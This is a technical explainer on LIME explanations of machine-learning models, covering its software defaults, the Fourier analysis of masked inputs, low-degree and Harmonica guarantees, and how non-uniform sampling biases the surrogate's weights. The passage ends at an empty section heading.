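# Non-uniform sampling and the lack of guarantees in LIME explanations

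## What does LIME compute?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it and tried it on classifiers of text and images. LIME treats the model as a black box, so it only needs to send inputs and read the outputs. Given one input, such as an email that a classifier has labelled, LIME removes parts of it at random, records how the output changes, and fits a much simpler model to those records. The user receives a short list of words or image patches, each with a number. The method is widely used. The original package had almost 11,900 stars (bookmarks by users) as of May 2025, and its code had last changed in July 2024, according to *Lime*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of open-source software.

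The weights in a LIME explanation can be read as predictions of how the model's output will change when features are removed. A blog post that comes with the package gives an example in which a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, classifies newsgroup posts as "atheism" or "Christianity". For one post, the forest gives atheism a probability of 0.57, and LIME attributes 0.14 and 0.12 of that to the words "Host" and "NNTP". Deleting both words should therefore lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the blog post reports that the forest's actual output was close to this. The explanation is useful because it shows that the forest, which classified 92.4% of test posts correctly, relied here on words from the message header.

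The one forecast from two words was correct, but a list of ten words implies 1,024 forecasts, one for each subset of words that could be deleted, and nobody who reads an explanation will test them all. This is why people want a guarantee, meaning a proof that the numbers in an explanation reflect the model in some stated sense. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) argue that every explanation method should come with some minimal proof of correctness. They ask why anyone would trust a method on a deep network if it cannot explain a linear model. To show why this matters, they cite a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a lower risk of death, probably because those patients had been treated the fastest. Reading a few explanations could expose a rule like that before a hospital used it, but only if the explanations match the model.

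Whether LIME offers any such guarantee is disputed. Zhang, He, Tan and Yuan argued in 2023 that it does not, because its sampling is not uniform, and that its explanations are therefore not "truthful" to the model. Judging this objection requires knowing fairly exactly what LIME computes, including some details that differ between the 2016 paper and the software people use.

### From an input to a list of weights

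LIME first divides the input into interpretable features, which are parts that a person can recognise and that the method can switch off. These are the distinct words in a text, or the superpixels in an image, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. LIME can use these features even if the model works on a different representation, such as word embeddings or three colour values per pixel.

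For an input with d interpretable features, a mask z is a vector with d entries, +1 for each feature that is kept and −1 for each feature that is removed. There are 2^d masks, and the one with +1 everywhere represents the original input. LIME draws many masks at random and rebuilds an input from each. For text, it deletes the chosen words, by default everywhere they occur. For images, it has to fill the removed patches with something. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed them out, while the software by default fills each patch with its own average colour. Removing a feature always means replacing it with something, and the explanation depends on the replacement. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) point out in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that a patch that already looks like its replacement can get a weight near zero even when the model depends on it.

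LIME then sends each rebuilt input to the model and records the output, written f(z) from here on. For a classifier, the output is the probability of one class, so each class needs its own explanation. This step takes most of the running time, which depends on the number of masks and the speed of the model, not on the size of the training data. In the 2016 experiments, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 masks took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network made by Google, took around ten minutes.

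Each sample next receives a proximity weight, larger when the mask removes less. The 2016 paper uses an exponential kernel,

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where x is the original input, D is a distance between x and the masked version, and the bandwidth σ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. The last step fits a surrogate g, a simple model that imitates f on masked inputs. In full generality the explanation is the solution of

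ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

Here G is the family of surrogates on offer (linear models, say, or small decision trees), L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. For a tree, Ω could be the depth. Ribeiro and colleagues work out the linear case, where g(z) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the mask entries and L is the weighted squared loss

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

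with the sum running over the sampled masks. A mistake on a lightly altered input costs more than the same mistake on a heavily altered one.

A linear model with hundreds of weights explains little to a human reader, so LIME caps the number of non-zero weights at K. The penalty Ω(g) is zero when g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise. Fitting the model therefore requires a search over subsets of features. With 50 words and K = 10 there are over ten billion subsets, each with its own least-squares problem, and "Why Should I Trust You?" calls the direct solution intractable. LIME instead uses a two-stage procedure called K-LASSO. The first stage runs the Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which forces many weights to exactly zero. Features enter the model as the penalty relaxes, and this stage stops at K features. The second stage discards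 the Lasso's weights, which the penalty has shrunk, and refits those K features by ordinary least squares. The Lasso is not guaranteed to pick the best K features, so K-LASSO may not minimize the objective even with unlimited samples.

Most users never run K-LASSO, because the Lasso is only one of several feature-selection options in the source code and is not the default. According to the documentation of the LIME package, the default adds features one at a time when the user wants six or fewer. For longer lists, the software fits all features at once and keeps those with the largest weights. The image version allows up to 100,000 features by default, so in practice it keeps every patch unless the user sets a lower K. The final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, with λ = 1. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis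 of LIME for Text Data*, argue that this penalty has little effect, since the loss grows with the number of samples (5,000 for text) and the penalty only with the number of words, a few dozen. In the tabular experiments of Garreau and von Luxburg, shrinkage became visible once λ reached 1,000. They caution that with small bandwidths, most proximity weights are close to zero and even λ = 1 starts to affect the fit.

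LIME's software writes masks with 1 for a feature that is kept and 0 for one that is removed. This report uses +1 and −1 instead because they make the mathematics of the following sections cleaner. Removing a feature changes its entry by one unit in 0/1 notation and by two units in +1/−1 notation. The surrogate's prediction has to be the same in both, so slopes are twice as large in 0/1 notation. For example, the 0.14 that LIME reports for "Host" is a slope of 0.07 here. The constant term changes too. In 0/1 notation it is the surrogate's value with every feature removed, and in +1/−1 notation it is the midpoint between that value and the surrogate's value for the intact input.

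### Drawing masks and weighting samples

The phrase "non-uniform sampling" runs together the rule for drawing masks, the weights that LIME attaches to them afterwards, and the joint effect of both. It is the joint effect that determines the result. Let p(z) be the probability of drawing mask z. With many samples, the average loss per sample approaches the sum over all masks of

p(z) · π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

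LIME's expected loss depends on the sampling probability p(z) and the kernel weight π_x(z) only through their product. Rescaled to sum to one over all masks, this product is a probability distribution, called the effective distribution here. In the limit of many samples, LIME fits the surrogate with the smallest average squared error under this distribution. The ridge penalty has no effect in this limit because it stays fixed while the total loss grows. Drawing masks directly from the effective distribution and weighting them equally would give the same surrogate in the limit. The two methods differ only in how noisy they are when samples are few, because a sample with a tiny weight requires a full query but contributes almost nothing to the fit.

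So what are p and π_x in practice? It depends on which LIME one means.

In the 2016 paper, LIME samples a mask by first picking how many features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picking that many features at random. Because there are more masks of some sizes than others, the masks are far from equally likely. The text version of the software does nearly the same, but it draws the number of words to remove, uniformly from 1 to d, and then removes a random set of that size. For a text with ten distinct words, the mask that deletes only the first word has probability 1/10 · 1/10, or 1 in 100, while a particular mask that deletes five words has probability 1/10 · 1/252, or 1 in 2,520. Under uniform sampling, each mask would have probability 1 in 1,024.

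According to both the source code and Garreau and Mardaoui, the image version of LIME keeps or hides each patch independently with probability 1/2. All 2^d masks of d patches are therefore equally likely, so the sampling is uniform, and any non-uniformity comes from the weights.

For text and images the software measures distance by the cosine between the 0/1 mask and a vector of ones. (Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested ordinary Euclidean distance for images.) If a mask removes s of d features, the cosine distance comes to 1 − √(1 − s/d), so the weight depends only on the fraction of features that are gone:

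weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²)).

The software's bandwidth ν differs from the paper's σ by a factor of √2, because the code takes the square root of the kernel. The default ν is 0.25 for images. The documentation gives 25 for text, but the code multiplies text distances by 100, so the two settings are equivalent. At this bandwidth, a mask that removes a tenth of the features has weight 0.98, one that removes half has weight 0.50, one that removes three quarters has weight 0.14, and one that removes all of them has weight about 0.0003. Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose ν, and they did not find the default satisfactory.

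A column such as "age" cannot be absent from a table, so tabular data needs a different notion of removal. By default, the tabular version of LIME divides each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For every new sample, it picks a bin at random for each column, independently of the other columns, and draws a value within that bin from a truncated normal distribution. A feature "stays" if the chosen bin contains the original value, which happens with probability 1/4, and its mask entry is then +1. Because exact values vary within the bins, samples with the same mask can produce different model outputs, and the surrogate fits the average output for each mask. Sampling the columns independently ignores any correlation between them, so some samples may combine values that never occur together in real data.

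The tabular weight is exp(−s / (2ν²)), where s is the number of columns in which the sample and the original fall in different bins. The documentation sets ν to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, while Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 under the root. With the documented value, a sample that matches the original in no column still has a weight of 0.41, so the weights do little to reduce the influence of distant samples.

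The table shows the effect of these defaults on an input with ten features. Its figures exclude the intact input, which the software always adds as one extra sample with weight 1.

| Version of the software | Rule for drawing masks | Default samples | Average share of features kept, before weighting | Average share kept under the effective distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | number of removals uniform from 1 to d, then a random set | 5,000 | 45% | 67% |
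| Image | each patch stays with probability 1/2 | 1,000 | 50% | 57% |
| Tabular | each column stays in its bin with probability 1/4 | 5,000 | 25% | 27% |

None of the three effective distributions is uniform. The text version favours light edits in both the draw and the weights. Under its effective distribution, the mask that deletes only the first of ten words is about 49 times as likely as a given mask that deletes five. The tabular version instead favours samples that share few bins with the original. Each column that falls outside the original's bin multiplies the weight by the same factor, so the columns remain independent after weighting and the effective distribution is a product distribution. The cosine weights do not factor this way, and in the image version they make the patches dependent, although the coin tosses were independent.

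LIME's explanations of images are less local than its name suggests. Garreau and Mardaoui work with images of roughly 100 patches. Each random sample keeps a patch with probability one half, so most samples keep about 50, and the chance that even one of 1,000 samples keeps at least 75 is about 3 in 10,000. The weights cannot favour nearby images that were never drawn, and at the default bandwidth they lower the average number of missing patches only from 50 to about 49. An image explanation from the standard software therefore describes how the model behaves on pictures with about half their content painted over, with the intact image included as one sample among a thousand.

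### Faithfulness as the authors put it

Ribeiro and colleagues aim only for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one it explains. They consider complete faithfulness often impossible unless the explanation fully describes the model. They also note that a feature can matter a great deal near one input and little overall, or the reverse.

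They also name two ways in which even this can fail. First, the interpretable features may be unable to express what the model is doing. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain, because the tone is in every patch. Second, the model may be strongly non-linear even close to the input, so there may be no faithful linear explanation. Drawing more samples, or drawing them differently, would not help with either problem.

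The LIME paper suggests estimating the faithfulness of each explanation on the sampled masks and showing the estimate to the user. The package computes a weighted R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, with 1 for a perfect fit. Going by the code in uithub's copy, the web page it generates shows the predicted probabilities, the bar chart of weights and the highlighted text, but not the score. The score is computed on the same samples used to fit the surrogate, so it makes the surrogate look better than it is when there are few samples compared with features. It also reflects the same effective distribution. For an image of 100 patches, a high score is evidence that the surrogate tracks the model on half-covered images, but only weak evidence about what happens when a single patch is removed.

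## What does an orthonormal basis guarantee when masks are uniform?

LIME's score describes one surrogate after it has been fitted. For surrogates fitted to uniform masks, there are proofs that, under stated conditions, a given number of queries will yield a surrogate of a given accuracy. Zhang, He and colleagues judge LIME by that standard in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022, revised 2023). The mathematics predates LIME and comes from the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of theoretical computer science that studies functions of yes/no variables.

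### One input, 2^d outputs

Explanation methods that work by removing features can treat an image network exactly as a function of yes/no variables, even though the network accepts any grid of pixels. They hold the input fixed and only switch features off, so with d features and a fixed rule for filling the gaps, there are exactly 2^d inputs they could send to the model. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this structure in 26 explanation methods, including LIME. The methods differ in how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they analyse (its prediction or its loss, for example), and how they summarise each feature's influence. According to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), they all rely on a function that assigns a number to each subset of features.

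So for explaining one input, the model is a list of 2^d numbers f(z), one for each mask. For a text of fifty words, the list has about 10^15 entries, which is too many to query, so we need to know how much of it a few thousand queries can determine.

### Parity functions

For a set S of features, the parity function χ_S multiplies the mask entries in S:

χ_S(z) = ∏ z_i, with the product running over the features i in S.

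The parity function of a subset S equals +1 when the mask removes an even number of the features in S and −1 when it removes an odd number. For a single feature, the parity is the mask entry z_i. For a pair, it is z_i·z_j, which is +1 when the mask keeps both features or removes both. For the empty set, it is the constant 1. There is one parity function per subset, so there are 2^d of them, as many as there are masks.

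Define the inner product of two functions of the mask as the average of their product over all masks, each counted equally:

⟨f, g⟩ = (1/2^d) · Σ f(z)g(z).

Under this inner product the parity functions are orthonormal. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) gives a short proof. The product of χ_S and χ_U is the parity of the features that belong to exactly one of the two sets, because any feature in both contributes z_i² = 1. If S and U are the same set, the product is 1 everywhere, so its average is 1. If they differ, at least one feature belongs to only one of them. Flipping that feature's entry flips the sign of the product, so the masks fall into pairs whose values cancel, and the average is 0.

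The cancellation requires both masks in each pair to have equal weight, which they do under the uniform distribution. If masks that change the input only a little had more weight than those that change it a lot, the pairs would not cancel.

Since there are 2^d orthonormal functions and a list of 2^d numbers to describe, every f has exactly one expansion

f(z) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(z), summed over all subsets S,

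called the Fourier expansion. Taking the inner product of both sides with χ_S removes every term but one and leaves f̂(S) = ⟨f, χ_S⟩. The Fourier coefficient is therefore the average of f(z)χ_S(z) over all masks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, suggests reading it as a correlation, which is large when the output tends to move with the parity pattern. For a single feature there is an even plainer reading. The coefficient f̂({i}) is half the difference between the model's average output with feature i kept and its average output with feature i removed, where the average runs over everything that can happen to the other features.

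Squaring the expansion and averaging gives Parseval's identity. The cross terms vanish because the parities are orthonormal, so

average of f(z)² = Σ f̂(S)².

### Two features and an AND

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if the words "not" and "good" are both present and 0 otherwise. Only one of the four masks gives a non-zero output, and on that mask every parity equals 1. Each coefficient is therefore an average of one 1 and three 0s:

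f(z) = 1/4 + z₁/4 + z₂/4 + z₁z₂/4.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the same expansion with minus signs on the single-feature terms, because its parities count the features that a mask keeps. The expansion satisfies Parseval's identity, since the average of f² is 1/4 and the squares of the four coefficients, each ±1/4, also sum to 1/4.

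A linear surrogate cannot contain the product z₁z₂. The table compares the model with the surrogate g(z) = 1/4 + z₁/4 + z₂/4, which keeps the other three terms.

| Words kept | z₁ | z₂ | z₁z₂ | Model f | Surrogate g | f − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| only "not" | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| only "good" | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| neither | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

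The surrogate is wrong by 1/4 on every mask and predicts a negative probability when both words are removed. Yet no linear function has a smaller average squared error under uniform masks.

To see why, apply Parseval's identity to the difference between any model and any surrogate. The fidelity error under uniform masks is

average of (f(z) − g(z))² = Σ (f̂(S) − ĝ(S))².

The total error is the sum of the squared errors in the individual coefficients, so the best surrogate with a given set of terms has the same coefficients as the model for those terms. Its remaining error is the sum of the squares of the model's other coefficients. Here that is (1/4)² = 1/16, as in the last column of the table.

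A coefficient therefore does not depend on which other terms are in the surrogate. When the AND is fitted with a constant and z₁ alone, the best fit is 1/4 + z₁/4. The weight of z₁ stays at 1/4 when z₂ is added, and when the product z₁z₂ is added as well. In an ordinary regression, adding a variable usually shifts the weights of the others because the variables are correlated, so a reader needs to know which variables were included to interpret a weight. Under uniform masks the reader does not need to know this, because any shifts are small and come only from sampling noise.

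### Estimating each coefficient alone

Because a Fourier coefficient is an average over masks, anyone can estimate it as pollsters estimate an average, by sampling. Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, built a learning method on this idea, now known as the low-degree algorithm. They wanted to learn functions that shallow logical circuits compute, and they proved that such functions have almost all of their squared Fourier weight on parities of few features. For explanations, the algorithm works as follows:

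1. Choose the set C of parities that the surrogate may use, such as the constant and all single features.
2. Draw T masks uniformly and query the model on each.
3. For every S in C, average f(z)χ_S(z) over the T samples, and use the result as the surrogate's coefficient.

There is no regression to solve, and the same T queries serve all the coefficients. The guarantee requires only that the model's output never exceeds some bound B in absolute value. As Zhang and colleagues state it, if

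T ≥ (2B²/ε²) · log(2|C|/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimated coefficient in C is within ε of the true one. Here |C| is the number of terms and the logarithm is natural.

The proof starts with a single set S. Under uniform masks, the expected value of f(z)χ_S(z) is Σ f̂(U)⟨χ_U, χ_S⟩, which orthonormality reduces to f̂(S). The samples are therefore independent numbers between −B and B whose mean is the coefficient being estimated. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely an average of bounded independent numbers is to be far from its mean. Here, it shows that the estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−Tε²/2B²). The probability that at least one of the |C| estimates is off by that much is then at most 2|C|·exp(−Tε²/2B²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for T gives the formula.

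Hoeffding's inequality holds for independent samples from any distribution, so the estimates converge even when sampling is not uniform. The sampling distribution determines the values they converge to. Under a non-uniform distribution, the inner products between different parities are generally not zero, so the same averages would converge just as reliably to a mixture of several coefficients.

A classifier's probability lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1/2 from it changes only the constant term and allows B = 1/2 instead of B = 1, which cuts the required number of samples to a quarter. The table applies the formula to a text of 50 distinct words with δ = 0.05.

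| Terms in the surrogate | Number of terms | Queries to get every coefficient within 0.05 | Queries to get the summed squared error of the coefficients below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant and single words | 51 | 1,525 | about 19,400 |
| also all pairs | 1,276 | 2,169 | about 692,000 |
| also all triples | 20,876 | 2,728 | about 14.2 million |

The third column grows very slowly because it depends on the number of terms only through a logarithm. Going from 51 terms to more than 20,000 less than doubles the number of queries. The size of the text affects this number only by changing the number of terms, even though the full list of outputs has 10^15 entries.

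The last column is less encouraging because small errors in many coefficients add up. To keep the total squared error below 0.01, each of the |C| coefficients must be accurate to within √(0.01/|C|), so the required sample grows roughly in proportion to |C|. Estimating all 2^d coefficients this way would be infeasible, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

These figures are worst-case bounds, and typical errors are smaller. If the 5,000 samples that LIME uses for text were uniform, the theorem would guarantee that all 51 coefficients are within 0.028 of the truth, or 0.055 in the 0/1 notation of LIME's software. That bound is loose compared with weights like the 0.14 for "Host" in the newsgroup example. But the standard deviation of each estimate would be at most 0.5/√5000, or about 0.007, so most coefficients would be much closer to the truth than the bound requires.

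Most of the queries in the last column are needed because of terms whose true coefficient is zero or nearly so, since each still adds sampling noise. Discarding terms with small estimates greatly reduces the number needed. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, proved that for a bounded function with no parity above a fixed size, the required number of queries then grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, although the constants grow very fast with that size. Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck (2022), in *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials*, showed that this logarithmic growth is the best possible and gave a bound with explicit constants for functions that have most of their weight on m terms. If 20 of the 1,276 terms in the table's middle row carried all the weight, their bound would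 require about 98,000 queries instead of 692,000, which is still around twenty times LIME's default.

All of these results assume uniform masks. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, describes the low-degree algorithm as a method for learning under the uniform distribution. Coverage functions illustrate how much this assumption can matter. A coverage function assigns each feature a set of items and outputs the total weight of the items in the union of the chosen features' sets. In *Learning Coverage Functions and Private Release of Marginals*, Feldman and Kothari (2013) give an algorithm that learns any such function from uniform samples in polynomial time. They also prove that learning these functions under arbitrary distributions is at least as hard as a learning problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. That hardness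 result concerns the worst-case distribution. LIME's distribution is fixed and known, so the result does not show that LIME's task is hard.

### Recovering a sparse model with the Lasso

Harmonica, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues recommend, also uses uniform masks and parities but fits all the coefficients together. Hazan, Klivans and Yuan (2017), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, designed it to choose a neural network's settings. Each query there requires training a network, so they had good reason to use few samples. The critique of LIME, which Yuan co-wrote, later applied Harmonica to explanations.

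Harmonica draws T uniform masks z₁, …, z_T, queries the model, and picks the coefficients a_S that minimise

Σ_t (Σ_S a_S χ_S(z_t) − f(z_t))² + λ Σ_S |a_S|,

with S running over the chosen set C. This is the Lasso, which LIME's original procedure also used to select features. Harmonica gives every sample equal weight and usually includes products of two or three features among its terms. Unlike ordinary least squares, which needs at least as many samples as terms to have a unique solution, the Lasso can work with fewer samples than terms if most of the true coefficients are close to zero.

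The theorem makes that condition precise. Let s be a bound on the sum of the absolute values of all the Fourier coefficients of f, and suppose that the squared coefficients outside C sum to at most ε/4. Then about

s²/ε · log|C|

samples suffice for a surrogate whose fidelity error under uniform masks is at most ε. The statement hides constant factors and further logarithms, so nobody can read an exact number of queries from it, as they can with the low-degree algorithm. It does show how the cost scales. Halving the permitted error doubles the samples, and doubling s quadruples them. Adding all triples to the singles and pairs of a 50-word text raises log|C| by 39%.

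The quantity s is small for some familiar models. The AND of two features has four coefficients of 1/4, so s = 1, and the same holds for an AND of any number of features. A decision tree is a sum of AND-like conditions, one per leaf, each multiplied by that leaf's output. A tree with 8 leaves that outputs probabilities therefore has s of at most 8, however many features the input has.

The factor s²/ε in the theorem comes from a counting argument. Call a coefficient large if its absolute value is at least ε/4s. The absolute values sum to at most s, so there can be no more than 4s²/ε large coefficients. The small ones matter little even in bulk. Each square is at most ε/4s times the coefficient's absolute value, so together the squares sum to at most ε/4. The proof then splits f into a main part, which consists of the constant and the large coefficients in C, and a remainder that it treats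 as noise. It uses orthonormality at three points:

- Recovering the main part relies on a theorem from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements. It says that the Lasso finds a sparse set of coefficients from random samples, provided that the basis functions are bounded and are orthonormal under the distribution that generates the samples.
- Different parities are uncorrelated under uniform masks. The variance of the remainder is therefore simply the sum of its squared coefficients, at most ε/2, and the noise stays small enough for the Lasso.
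- Parseval's identity converts the small error in the recovered coefficients into a small error in the surrogate's predictions.

The proof requires samples from the distribution under which the basis is orthonormal. Hazan and colleagues state their lemma for any bounded orthonormal basis sampled this way, then use parities and uniform masks throughout. The proof also tolerates errors in the model's outputs, even adversarial ones, though the guarantee weakens in proportion to their average square. They could not see how to get this tolerance from the low-degree algorithm.

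### The truthful gap

Both algorithms estimate the coefficients in C and ignore the rest, so neither can promise a surrogate that equals the model. Zhang and colleagues define a weaker goal that the algorithms can reach. Let V be the set of all functions that the parities in C can build. The truthful gap of a surrogate g is

‖f − g‖² − the smallest value of ‖f − v‖² over all v in V,

where ‖·‖² is the average square under uniform masks. It measures how much worse g is than the best surrogate with the same terms. They call g truthful when the gap is zero.

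Parseval's identity turns this definition into a simple formula. Since g has no terms outside C, its fidelity error is the sum of (f̂(S) − ĝ(S))² over the sets in C plus the sum of f̂(S)² over the sets outside it. The best v matches every coefficient in C and is left with the second sum alone. Subtracting leaves

truthful gap = Σ (f̂(S) − ĝ(S))², summed over S in C.

The second sum, which no choice of coefficients could reduce, has cancelled. The low-degree theorem's guarantee on the coefficients therefore also bounds the truthfulness gap. If every coefficient in C is within ε of its true value, the gap is at most |C|ε². The last column of the table of queries above gives this bound.

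For the AND of "not" and "good", the surrogate 1/4 + z₁/4 + z₂/4 has a gap of zero and is truthful, although it is wrong on all four masks. The surrogate 1/2 + z₁/4 + z₂/4 is exactly right when both words are present or both are absent, and wrong by 1/2 on the other two masks. Its constant is off by 1/4, so its gap is 1/16, and its fidelity error is 1/8, twice that of the truthful surrogate. Many users would still prefer it, because it agrees with the model on the text they asked about. "Truthful" in this technical sense means that the reported coefficients are right as averages over all masks, not that the predictions are right.

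The reason for this goal is a result that Zhang and colleagues call the impossible trinity. They imagine a doctor whose AI system recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1, 1 and 2 units to three test results. Without the third result, the system recommends 3 units for the same patient, not the 2 that the explanation implied. Ideally, an explanation would be interpretable (it belongs to some class of simple functions), efficient (it equals the model's output on the input in question) and consistent (it stays the same function for every masked version of the input). No method can achieve all three for a model outside the simple class, because a single function that equalled the model on every mask would be the model, which is not simple. This is close to a restatement of the definitions, but it shows that one simple explanation for all masks must be wrong on some of them. Truthfulness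 then requires that the errors come only from the missing terms.

### What the guarantees leave out

A truthful surrogate can miss the model's behaviour entirely if that behaviour lies outside C. Suppose a model outputs 1 when a mask removes an even number of four particular words and 0 otherwise. Its expansion is 1/2 + z₁z₂z₃z₄/2. A surrogate with all singles, pairs and triples would be truthful with every weight at zero, and a reader would conclude that no word has any effect, even though deleting any one of the four flips the output. Real classifiers rarely behave like this, but the theorems do not exclude it. Unlike the truthful gap, the fidelity error would reveal the failure. It equals 1/4 here, and anyone can estimate it by querying the model on fresh masks.

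Harmonica's theorem also assumes that the model is nearly sparse, with a modest s and little weight outside C. Zhang and colleagues do not consider this a strong assumption. They argue that a model that violates it spreads its weight over many high-order terms, and that no existing method could explain such a model consistently and meaningfully. This is a reasonable way to decide which models are worth explaining with Harmonica, but it gives no evidence that a particular network is nearly sparse on a particular input. The assumption may often be close enough in practice, since Harmonica had lower errors than LIME in their experiments on text and images, and later work on language models relies on a similar sparsity.

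The most important limit for LIME is that every guarantee in this section concerns an average over all masks. As with LIME's image samples, nearly all of these masks remove about half of the input. For a text of 50 words, only about two masks in a billion delete five words or fewer. A surrogate can therefore do very well on average and still fail completely on the text that the user sees. Suppose a text has ten words, and a model outputs 1 if all ten are present and 0 otherwise. All 1,024 Fourier coefficients equal 1/1024. The best linear surrogate is truthful, and its fidelity error is below 0.001, but for the intact text it predicts 11/1024, or about 0.01, while the model outputs 1. This is consistent with the theorems because the intact text is only one of the 1,024 masks in the average.

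Zhang and colleagues recognise that users care about the neighbourhood of the input. They distinguish the uniform distribution, which they use to design the algorithm, from the distribution on which they judge an explanation. They also propose a variant, Harmonica-local, that samples close to the input, which makes the surrogate more accurate there and less accurate elsewhere. However, local sampling violates the condition on which the proofs depend. Most entries are +1 in masks that remove only a few features, so z_i no longer averages to zero and the parities are no longer orthonormal.

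## What changes when the masks are not uniform?

Zhang and colleagues argue against LIME in one paragraph of an appendix. They accept that LIME works towards a small fitting error and could easily use products of features as well as single features, but they call the approach "purely heuristic, without any theoretical guarantees". They object that LIME's sampling distribution is not uniform, which makes it "difficult to incorporate the orthonormal basis". They conclude that the model LIME computes "is not truthful".

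That paragraph contains four claims:

1. No theorem guarantees anything about LIME's output.
2. LIME's distribution over masks is not uniform.
3. Without uniform masks, LIME cannot easily use an orthonormal basis.
4. LIME's surrogate is therefore not truthful.

The claim about the distribution is correct for all three versions of the software once the proximity weights are counted. The claim about theorems was already doubtful when Zhang and colleagues made it, since Garreau and von Luxburg had been proving results about LIME since 2020. It is harder to judge whether non-uniform masks make the surrogate untruthful, which depends on what happens to a least-squares fit when the parity functions are no longer orthonormal.

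### How the distribution enters the coefficients

Let μ be any probability distribution over masks. For LIME, the relevant μ is the effective distribution, which combines the sampling distribution with the proximity weights. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) prove in *GLIME* that sampling from this effective distribution, instead of weighting the samples, leaves the expected fit unchanged apart from a rescaling of the penalty. *s-LIME* (2022) has a similar lemma.

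The inner product of two functions is now their average product under μ, written E_μ[f·g]. The Gram matrix G lists these inner products for all pairs of parities:

G_SU = E_μ[χ_S χ_U].

Since the product χ_S χ_U is a parity, each entry of G is the average of a parity. The diagonal entries are always 1. Under uniform masks all other entries are 0, so G is the identity matrix. Under a non-uniform distribution, some off-diagonal entries are nonzero. In *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) call this a "distributional mismatch" between standard Fourier analysis and most real data.

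The uniform distribution is the only one that makes all the parities orthonormal. The probability μ(z) is a function of the mask, and its Fourier coefficients are the averages E_μ[χ_S] divided by 2^d. If the parities are orthonormal, every average except the one for the empty set is zero, so μ(z) must be constant.

The entries are easy to work out when each feature is kept with the same probability p, independently of the others. A mask entry then averages m = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and a parity of k features averages m^k. For example, if p = 3/4, then m = 1/2, so two single features have an inner product of 1/4, and a single feature has an inner product of 1/2 with any pair that contains it.

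Now fit a surrogate g whose terms are the parities in a set C, and let R be the set of all the parities left out. Least squares chooses the coefficients b so that the residual f − g averages to zero under μ when multiplied by any parity in C. Writing f as its Fourier expansion turns these conditions into a set of linear equations:

G_CC b = G_CC f̂_C + G_CR f̂_R.

Here f̂_C and f̂_R are the model's Fourier coefficients on the included and omitted terms, G_CC is the block of the Gram matrix for pairs of included terms, and G_CR is the block that pairs included terms with omitted ones. If every mask has some positive probability, G_CC has an inverse, and

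b = f̂_C + G_CC⁻¹ G_CR f̂_R.

The first part is what a fit to uniform masks would give. The second part is omitted-variable bias, in which the model's terms that the surrogate leaves out contribute to the coefficients of the terms it includes. For example, if a regression of wages on schooling leaves out ability, the schooling coefficient includes some of ability's effect, because the two are correlated. Similarly, a linear surrogate has no term for an interaction between two words, so if the interaction correlates with the words under μ, part of it ends up in their individual weights.

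Drawing more samples does not remove the bias, because the formula already describes the limit of infinitely many samples. The bias disappears if G_CR is zero or if the model has no terms in R. For a linear surrogate of two or more features, G_CR is zero only when the masks are uniform, so no other distribution removes the bias for every model. If the model has no terms in R, the bias is zero under any distribution that gives every mask a nonzero probability.

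Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state a more general result for linear regression in *Models as Approximations, Part I*. The best linear fit depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true response is nonlinear. They point out that two studies can therefore use the same variables, measure the same response, and estimate different slopes without either having made a mistake. Two LIME runs with different bandwidths can differ for the same reason. Garreau and Mardaoui prove a special case for images, that the bandwidth has no effect on LIME's limiting weights if the model is a linear function of the pixels, because a linear model has no interactions to leave out.

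Buja and colleagues show that nonlinearity also makes the slopes vary from sample to sample, even when the response has no noise. For text and images, the model normally returns the same output whenever it receives the same mask. If that output were linear in the mask entries, a least-squares fit without a penalty would recover the weights exactly from any sufficiently varied set of masks, so every run would agree. The nonlinear terms that shift LIME's weights therefore also make them differ between random seeds. Taking more samples reduces the differences between seeds but does not remove the shift.

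### Two features that cancel

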